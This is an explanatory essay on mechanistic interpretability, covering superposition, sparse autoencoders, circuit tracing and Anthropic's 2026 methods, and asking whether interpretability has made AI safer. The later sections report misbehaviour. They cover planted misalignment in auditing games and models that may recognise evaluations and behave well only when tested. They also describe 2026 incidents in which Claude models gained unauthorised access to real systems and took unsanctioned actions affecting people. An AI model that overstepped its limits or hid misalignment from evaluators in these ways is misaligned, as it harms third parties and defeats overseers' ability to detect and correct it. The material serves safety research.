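- The mixing may be an accident of training. Shi and colleagues describe research by Lecomte and others on networks with enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty on activity can keep them there.
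- The neuron may represent a single feature that people fail to recognise. Elhage and colleagues couldn't rule this out for a neuron that responded to cats' heads, cats' paws and the fronts of cars, but they reasonably thought it less likely.

The SoLU results count somewhat against the accidental explanation. If features shared neurons only by chance, separating them should have reduced performance very little, but SoLU without the extra normalisation reduced it as much as making the model 30 to 50% smaller. This isn't conclusive, because the function may have made training harder for other reasons, a problem the team had first added layer normalisation to address.

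Later success in finding clear features doesn't settle whether large language models use superposition either. Barez and colleagues note that many of these features are much clearer than individual neurons, and some demonstrably affect what models do. But the methods can also find interpretable features in a network without superposition, so they still call it a hypothesis for large language models.

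The assumption that a feature is a single direction may also be too simple. According to Shi and colleagues, other researchers have found that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. Superposition could be real and still explain only part of what is inside an MLP layer.

### Superposition and the scaling laws

A language model's token embedding almost has to use superposition. If every token in GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 counts as a feature, the embedding has about four times as many features as dimensions.

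In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this observation to explain why larger models have a lower loss. They gave the features in Anthropic's toy model different frequencies, as words have in real text, and adjusted the training method to vary the amount of superposition without changing the data.

With weak superposition, the network stores the most common features and drops the rest, so its loss depends on how often the dropped ones appear. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.5. If the network has m dimensions and stores m features, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m^0.5, and doubling m reduces it by about 29%. For other frequency patterns, the loss may not follow a power law.

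With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and most of the loss comes from interference between them. When many directions share m dimensions and spread out as evenly as possible, their typical overlap is about 1/√m. The loss depends on the square of the overlap, so it is proportional to 1/m. This scaling held for a wide range of feature frequencies, as long as a few features weren't far more common than the rest. It might explain why scaling laws are so regular even though text is so varied.

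The team then looked at four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Their token directions did overlap, by roughly the amount that the theory predicts. The researchers fitted the loss with a formula containing a constant for whatever doesn't depend on the model's size:

L = C / m^0.91 + constant

The exponent is slightly below 1, with an uncertainty of 0.04. By this formula, doubling a model's width removes about 47% of the loss that depends on size. Kaplan and colleagues' figure of 5% isn't comparable, because it is the reduction in total loss from doubling parameters, not width. For the Chinchilla family of models, Liu and colleagues inferred an exponent of 0.88.

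This result doesn't establish the cause. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so finding this pattern in real models shows little about what they have learned. Wider models also usually have more layers, and some of the improvement must come from better processing in those layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this, and had to assume that the two kinds of loss shrink at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support a connection but that the mechanism is still unproven.

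If the connection is real, scaling and interpretability, the two subjects Anthropic's founders brought with them from OpenAI, are more closely related than they seemed in 2021. Scaling would work partly because wider models can pack features together with less interference, and the same packing would make their neurons hard to read. Developers would also have a reason to want more superposition. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging it in training so that smaller models can match larger ones. Doing so might save a good deal of computing power, but it would make the models' neurons harder to understand.

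## Did the early work lead to methods that work on large models?

By 2024 Anthropic's researchers had used the idea of superposition to extract millions of readable features from one of the company's commercial models. A year later they could trace some features through the steps of a single prediction. Both methods build directly on the early papers, but they explain only part of what a large model does. Anthropic's two main new methods of 2026 are better at showing what a model represents than how it computes.

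### Why clearer models weren't the answer

Anthropic tried all the approaches that "Toy Models of Superposition" had suggested. Building models without superposition seemed the cleanest, and Bricken and colleagues describe going as far as building models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but a single neuron could still respond to unrelated things.

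Training can favour a neuron that responds to more than one feature, even if those features never occur together. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and each text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but has to guess among three tokens in the other cases, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes A and B.

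Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture, such as SoLU, could never make every neuron in a language model interpretable. The remaining option was to decode ordinary models after training. Researchers elsewhere have since trained transformers with far fewer connections. These models have more readable circuits but are less capable.

### How a sparse autoencoder undoes superposition

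A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a large set. Let x be the list of neuron activities in an MLP layer for one token. The autoencoder calculates

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x' = W_d f + b_d

Here f lists the activity of each feature, and x' is the attempt to rebuild x from them. W_e and W_d are matrices of weights, and b_e and b_d are biases. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary. Training minimises

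L = |x − x'|² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, with weight λ.

For example, take two neurons and three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If both neurons have an activity of 1, the autoencoder can reconstruct this with the first two features at 1 each or with the third alone at 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 for the first and 0.14 for the second, so training favours the one that uses a single feature. The penalty also means the best solution is always slightly inaccurate, because lowering the third feature from 1.41 to 1.36 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error.

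Recovering a long list of features from a shorter list of neurons is usually impossible, because many different combinations of features could produce the same neuron activations. As in the toy model, recovery becomes possible when nearly all the features are zero. The autoencoder relies on this sparsity, which also makes superposition worthwhile.

Mathematicians have stronger methods for separating features than the sparse autoencoder, but Bricken and colleagues preferred it because a stronger method might find features that the model itself can't access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features as the model is.

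### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

The first full demonstration, in October 2023, used a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity. They focused on a dictionary with 4,096 features, about 460 of which were almost never active.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also looked at the 20 passages that most activated each neuron and found only one Arabic passage across all the neurons, so someone who studied the neurons one by one would have missed the feature.

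Anthropic had learned from its mistake with SoLU, where evaluators saw only the strongest activations. This time the rater, one of the researchers, judged examples from the whole range of activations without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. A score above 8 meant that the feature or neuron was fairly easy to interpret, and a score of 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

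An autoencoder might find patterns in text that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. It found many features for single tokens, but the others made little sense. The original features' effects on the model's predictions are also good evidence that the model uses them, because the autoencoder was trained without the model's output.

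When the team replaced the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer normally provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. These figures overstate how much the autoencoder captures, because the missing part probably contains a great many rare features, each of which hardly affects the average loss.

Other researchers reached the same method independently. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) also started from the idea that superposition causes polysemantic neurons, and the manuscript was already out when Anthropic published. Bricken and colleagues found other groups' results on multi-layer models somewhat reassuring, since their own model had only one layer.

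*Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024, with autoencoders of up to 34 million features. The researchers chose the training settings using scaling laws, the founders' other speciality. They also trained the autoencoders on the residual stream in the middle of the model instead of on the neurons. The 2021 framework had mostly avoided interpreting the contents of the residual stream.

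Many of the features were surprisingly general. They responded to the same concept in several languages and even in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and others represented errors in code or excessive praise. When the researchers held the bridge feature at a high value, the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers.

This largely answers Filan's doubts about larger networks, because people no longer have to inspect neurons by hand to find features. But a feature that changes a model's answers is only one part of a circuit, and features from one layer don't show what activated them or how later layers use them.

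### How circuit tracing works

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder, a variation on the sparse autoencoder, to connect features across layers. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity from that same activity. The transcoder can therefore take the MLP layer's place. In their version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.

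Replacing every MLP layer in this way gives a "replacement model", in which features replace the neurons and attention works as before. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

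A model that often gives different answers from the original can't explain it very well, so for each prompt the researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong and fix the attention weights at their values in the original run. The output then matches exactly, but it would match even if the features were badly chosen, so the match doesn't show that the explanation is right.

Fixing the attention weights and the normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another easy to calculate:

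contribution = (activity of the earlier feature) × (weight between the two features)

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the input of "Texas". An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt's tokens, through the features, to the predicted token. It also has error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes all but the most influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%.

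### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its best-known example, the model answers "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model could have memorised a link between the two cities or worked out the state first.

The graph indicates that the model reaches "Austin" by two routes. In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital, and together these promote "Austin". The second connects Dallas directly to Austin.

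The researchers then tested the Texas step in the original model by replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced. Olah's team had wanted this kind of evidence in 2020.

Other predictions are less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the sum, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

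Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. When they removed one feature and measured the effect on another, the ranking of the effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking the graphs predicted. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers. In the individual case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the layers where this had the greatest effect, so those tests support the broad outline of a circuit much better than its details.

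*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even in those cases, the graphs explained only a small part of what the model was doing. This is real progress, since nobody in 2021 could trace a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin through a commercial model. But the method is still a research tool because it fails on about three prompts in four, and the published examples naturally come from the successes.

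### What the graphs leave out

The largest omission in the graphs is why an attention head attended to a particular token. They show only what information the head moved. Ameisen and colleagues give an example that a two-layer model could have handled in 2021, in which a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". An induction head finds "Sally" because "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made "Sally" more likely to come next, so the new method explains less about this prompt than the old one.

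It also fails on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature that marks B as the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part four months later. Their method explains attention through pairs of features, which follows from the 2021 formula for attention scores. If the vector at each position is a sum of features, multiplying out the formula gives

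score(i, j) = Σ_s Σ_t a_s a_t (d_s^T W_QK d_t)

where a_s and d_s are the activity and direction of a feature at the current position, and a_t and d_t are those of a feature at the earlier one. A large term means that this pair of features draws the head's attention. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens, so this adds a lot to graphs that were already hard to read.

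Unexplained error is another problem. Even with 30 million features, the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The error is often worst on unusual text. In one test, the model refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

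The graphs also show only active features, although it can matter that a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model confidently invents a fact, researchers have to know why those features were inactive. They found this circuit by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up "Michael Batkin", but this method works only if someone already suspects what to compare.

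### Are the features the right ones?

The number of features that researchers find depends partly on the size of the dictionary they choose. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64 text. With 4,096 features, this split into three. One responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded readable text. Nobody had thought to look for that last distinction, so splitting can be informative.

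Features can also be too specific to show what researchers are looking for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders reduced the error but made the features even more specific. The researchers therefore grouped related features by hand, as they did with "Texas" and "capital", so the clean diagram of the Dallas circuit depends partly on human judgement about which features belong together.

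Features also vary between training runs, although less than neurons do. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers from different random starting points and matched each feature in one with the most similar feature in the other. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is decent evidence that many features are more than accidents of training, and it gives some support to Olah's universality claim. But half the features had a correlation below 0.72, either because the two transformers had learned different things or because the autoencoders had divided the same things up differently.

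A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's output while computing it differently from the original model. In one example, ordinary per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder reduced this to a single step, which is easier to read but may be less faithful to the model.

These features are expensive to find. A cross-layer feature needs a separate set of output weights for each later layer because it can write to all of them. In the 18-layer model, where the transcoder covers 17 layers, the average feature needs nine sets. Checking descriptions of features can cost even more than finding them. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues estimated that having a language model predict the activity of 100,000 features from their descriptions would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens.

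Researchers outside Anthropic have nevertheless used circuit tracing too. Anthropic released its circuit tracing tools in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

### What remains of the 2021 framework

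Circuit tracing is largely the 2021 framework with the MLP layers added. The researchers still treat the residual stream as a sum, hold the attention weights fixed, and separate where a head attends from what it moves. The weight between two distant features is a version of the 2021 paper's "virtual weights". Elhage and colleagues lacked a way to interpret the MLP neurons in 2021, and work on superposition showed them what kind of method they needed to build. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah returned to the framework using features that the team could not extract in 2021.

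The main drawback of attribution graphs is that they are less general. Each graph describes one prediction on one prompt, while the tables from 2021 described what a small model would do with any text. Ameisen and colleagues also studied the weights between features directly, which should apply to every prompt. But because millions of features share the residual stream, even two that are never active together can have a large weight between them. The researchers could interpret the weights when they looked only at features active on simple addition problems.

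Researchers have mostly stopped using individual neurons as units of analysis, but they still study individual attention heads. In May 2026, Anthropic published *HeadVis*, an interactive tool for studying them. Studying weights directly was central to the early papers, but researchers now usually do it after they have found features from a model's activity.

### Anthropic's methods of 2026

Sparse autoencoders are still in use. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affect what the model writes. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reported that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether changing the feature will alter the model's behaviour. The June edition describes autoencoders that work with averages over a whole turn of a conversation instead of single tokens.

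The two larger papers of the year use different methods. In July, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into a short list of words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same and later positions, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix, J, that stands in for all the remaining layers:

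lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here h is the residual stream at that layer, norm is the model's normalisation step, and W_U is the unembedding matrix from the 2021 equations. The top words are those that h would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although neither number appeared in the output. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer", and when they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model named rugby instead.

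They also split the model's representations of concepts into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Yet swapping it for another concept's readable part put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. This is strong evidence that the lens finds something the model uses when it reports what it is thinking of.

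It is also a reminder of how much the lens misses. The part of the residual stream that it can describe never exceeded 10% of the variance in any layer. It finds only concepts that match a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. (The "global workspace" of the title comes from a theory of consciousness, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss that comparison.)

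The other method, from May, describes activations in whole paragraphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) kept the principle of the sparse autoencoder but replaced its list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a description, and a second, shortened copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction.

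The models first train on summaries written by Claude, after which their reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance. Full training raises this to 60–80%. The reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers found little sign of one, since rephrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction.

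The descriptions can reveal a model's plans. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted the difference back into a change in the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

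The descriptions often contain false details. If a text is about a royal dynasty, the description may name a king whom the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more often true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model is thinking in that way.

The method is also slow. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation requires generating about 5 million tokens.

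Natural language autoencoders give up much of the original aim of mechanistic interpretability. A large language model writes the descriptions, and nobody can follow how it arrives at them. The descriptions may capture what a model represents at one point, but they don't show the algorithm that produced that representation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the autoencoders to generate hypotheses and testing these with other methods. In one case, they used an attribution graph to confirm that Claude had already worked out the answer to an arithmetic problem before a software tool returned a different answer.

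## Has interpretability made AI systems safer so far?

Interpretability has helped researchers find a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, and it has exposed mistakes in training data. There is much less evidence that it has made any released model safer. Anthropic's founders hoped it would catch dangerous problems that tests of behaviour miss. To do that, a method has to find an important problem that an easier method would have missed, and the developer has to act on the finding. As of December 2026, there is little public evidence that interpretability has met any of these conditions.

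### A planted flaw

The most direct test was an Anthropic auditing experiment, which Amodei described in his 2025 essay. A "red team" deliberately gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Several "blue teams" then had to work out what was wrong with it. More than one team succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools.

Olah's group at OpenAI had played a similar game by 2019, but its auditors could use only interpretability tools. Success could therefore show that the tools worked, but not that auditors needed them. The 2025 experiment also allowed other methods, so interpretability could be compared with them.

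Interpretability did not clearly outperform other methods in the experiment. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on it, later acknowledged in an online discussion that semantic search, which finds passages with similar meanings even when their wording differs, had been a good alternative. An auditor can use it to look for suspicious material in a model's training data. Marks concluded that understanding training data without interpretability was easier than he had realised. He thought results like this should lower people's estimate of how much interpretability is needed.

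Semantic search has limits too. A company can search its own training data, but an outside evaluator often can't. The search also works only if the flaw has left recognisable traces in the text. If a model learned a bad habit during reinforcement learning because the habit happened to earn rewards, there may be no revealing document to find. There would then be fewer alternatives to interpretability, but an experiment with a planted flaw can't show how well interpretability would work in such a case.

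The advantage of a planted flaw is that the organisers know the right answer. However, the blue teams also knew that there was something to find, whereas a real auditor must be able to recognise a sound model. And a single flaw reveals little about how often a method works, no matter how many teams find it. If a method finds each flaw with probability r, it finds n different flaws in a row with probability r^n. The lowest value of r that is still reasonably consistent with n successes, at the usual 95% confidence level, is 0.05^(1/n):

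| Different planted flaws, all found | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Anthropic would therefore need 29 successes in a row to show that its auditors find at least 90% of such flaws. It would also need to include some models without such flaws, to measure false alarms. Amodei did not claim that the experiment established a detection rate. He wrote that it had given Anthropic practical experience and that the company still had to scale up the methods.

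### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

In 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team put sparse autoencoders to a harder test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had done a lot of work on these tools, but they couldn't check them against a language model's true features because nobody has a list of them. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with difficult safety problems, they should already make some practical task easier.

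The task they chose was to recognise when a user is asking for something harmful. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which takes the list of numbers x at one point in the model and calculates

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the bias b. For the autoencoder version, the researchers replaced x with a few of the autoencoder's features. They hoped that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would ignore accidental patterns in the training examples and so do better on unfamiliar prompts.

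The team used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, with 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples from different sources. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, texts meant to get round a model's refusals, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as those that asked the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters without carrying it out.

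| Type of probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's own activity | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts |
| One autoencoder feature | Failed to fit even the training examples |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good on familiar kinds of prompt, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Features from an autoencoder with extra training on chats | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |
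| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | Significantly worse than the ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar prompts |

The probe on the reconstruction could use everything the autoencoder had kept, so its result suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. If, for example, harmful intent shifts a probe's reading by 2 units and readings otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold halfway between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts misclassifies about 2% of prompts. If the reconstruction keeps only half of the shift and the variation stays the same, a threshold halfway between the new averages misclassifies about 16%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce most of a model's activity and still lose much of the information needed to detect harmful intent.

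The autoencoders also helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. Without this discovery, the linear probe might have learned to detect brackets, so the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. But the team thought it could have found the problem in other ways, given more time.

Independent results are similar. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that autoencoders sometimes beat standard methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve performance. Simple alternatives did about as well at spotting accidental patterns in data.

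Smith and colleagues then cut back their basic research on sparse autoencoders. They say the probing experiment alone would not have justified this, but other researchers had also reported disappointing results when using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour, and most successes seemed niche or contrived. Smith's team still considered autoencoders useful for investigating unexplained failures, but thought the field had probably over-invested in them.

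They planned instead to compare models, study models trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. They contrasted a "pragmatic" approach with the ambitious search for a model's true units, and DeepMind's team has since described its interpretability research more generally as pragmatic. Researchers who take this approach start with a practical problem and choose whichever method solves it, even if the method leaves most of the model unexplained.

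### Was it a fair test?

Marks thought DeepMind had tested the wrong thing, because even a perfect autoencoder, which would split a model's activity into clear concepts and leave nothing out, might not produce better probes. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on a few concepts that people understand. He was glad someone had tested this, but had seen no strong reason to expect interpretability to help.

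Another participant objected that the linear probe had an unfair advantage because it was trained on examples of what to look for. An autoencoder has to find concepts without those examples, and the model's own concept may differ a little from what people mean by harmful intent. The participant compared this to a general whose foreign recruits have a slightly different idea of honour, and who can predict their behaviour better by learning what they mean by it. A fairer test might therefore be to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

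This objection is a good reason not to judge autoencoders in general by this result. It is less helpful to someone who needs a monitor for harmful requests, because a monitor has to detect what people mean by harm. Nanda, another member of the DeepMind team, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance from the autoencoders, but such a large gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts.

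It isn't obvious whether the probe's success counts for or against interpretability. A probe reads the model's internal activations, and Smith and colleagues expected probes to have many uses as monitors that use little compute to detect unsafe behaviour. But Marks didn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only to classify. A probe used that way doesn't show how the model reached its answer. By that definition, the experiment shows that at least one important safety task doesn't need interpretability.

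Marks saw a better use for interpretability in cases where nobody can collect the right examples. Suppose a model always says what it thinks the human believes, and in every available example the model believes the same thing. The examples can't show whether the model is being honest or just agreeable, so nobody can train a probe to tell the difference. Researchers might still tell the two apart if they could recognise the relevant features by their meaning. In 2021, Olah had a similar worry about models that do the right thing for the wrong reasons.

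Marks and other researchers had shown a small version of this by reducing a biography classifier's reliance on gender without any labelled examples that isolated gender. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought. A participant also doubted that the problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into creating suitable examples as into interpretability. This is probably the most important disagreement in the discussion, and a few simple tasks can't resolve it.

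### Can it reliably find deception?

Nanda's doubts deserve some weight because he was a core author of the 2021 framework. In 2025 he argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. His comments on sparse autoencoders give part of the reason. These tools miss some features, and the features they do find often stay inactive when their concept is present. Sometimes a more specific feature activates in place of a general one, so the general feature stays inactive in those cases. A "deception" feature with this fault might activate on most lies but not on one particular kind.

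Incomplete coverage makes this worse. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the researchers had found about 3% of them at most. Coverage is higher for common concepts, which autoencoders tend to find first. But a model might use a dangerous concept very rarely, and the researchers could easily have missed it.

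In their AI Frontiers critique, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large AI models are too complex for researchers to explain by working up from small parts. The circuits Anthropic has traced since 2024 show that researchers can explain some behaviours this way. But the argument remains plausible for whole models, because Anthropic's graphs gave real insight on only about a quarter of prompts, and even then explained only a small part of what happened in the model.

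Marks accepted much of this in his reply. He distinguished his own hopes from "enumerative safety", the plan to make a model safe by listing everything in it. He wrote that people who had been counting on that plan probably did have to change their minds considerably. He had never been sure that a complete and exact account would be much more useful than a vague one, and he thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already. This is a striking position for someone at Anthropic, whose researchers argued in 2022 that ruling out a dangerous feature would require a complete list. It is also easier to test, because it implies that practical benefits should be visible by now.

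Another participant argued that methods using only a model's inputs and outputs often answer today's questions well enough but may not do so for future models. Interpretability would then still be worth developing, as long as researchers compare every new result with strong alternatives.

### What Anthropic's risk reports rely on

Amodei expected that checking a model's internals would become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models before release. Since 2025 the company has published reports on how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe through their own actions, and these reports help show how much weight it gives to interpretability.

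The first of these, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and warned that the evaluations could miss misaligned reasoning, and that the low risk depended partly on the models' limited capabilities. When it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

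Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on misalignment on eight claims. None of them is that researchers have examined a model's internals and found no dangerous aims. The claim closest to the founders' original hopes is that severe misalignment of a pervasive kind, unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four arguments:

| Basis of the argument | Anthropic's conclusion about such misalignment |
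|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Like the two filters in Amodei's 2022 argument, these four make a strong case only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Interpretability could contribute most to the alignment assessment, where researchers can look inside the finished model as well as test it.

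The Risk Report acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned before the assessment, which never raises a false alarm. If the assessment misses 30% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 3%. If it misses 80%, because most misaligned models recognise the test, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. Anthropic therefore needs to know whether a model has recognised a test. The model may not write its suspicions down, so its internal activity is a natural place to look for them.

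METR also reviewed the misalignment part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low in July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

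The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. If they are right, neither interpretability nor any other safety method deserves much credit for the low risk so far. The protection that limited capabilities provide also disappears as models improve. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August.

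### How Anthropic found four break-ins

A series of incidents in 2026 shows how Anthropic detects dangerous behaviour in practice. On 30 July, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and Claude was connected to the real internet.

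According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these cases by using AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had happened that January.

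The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic thus found all four incidents by reading what its models had written and done. A different problem emerged when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The Institute observed this behaviour in its tests and reported it in August.

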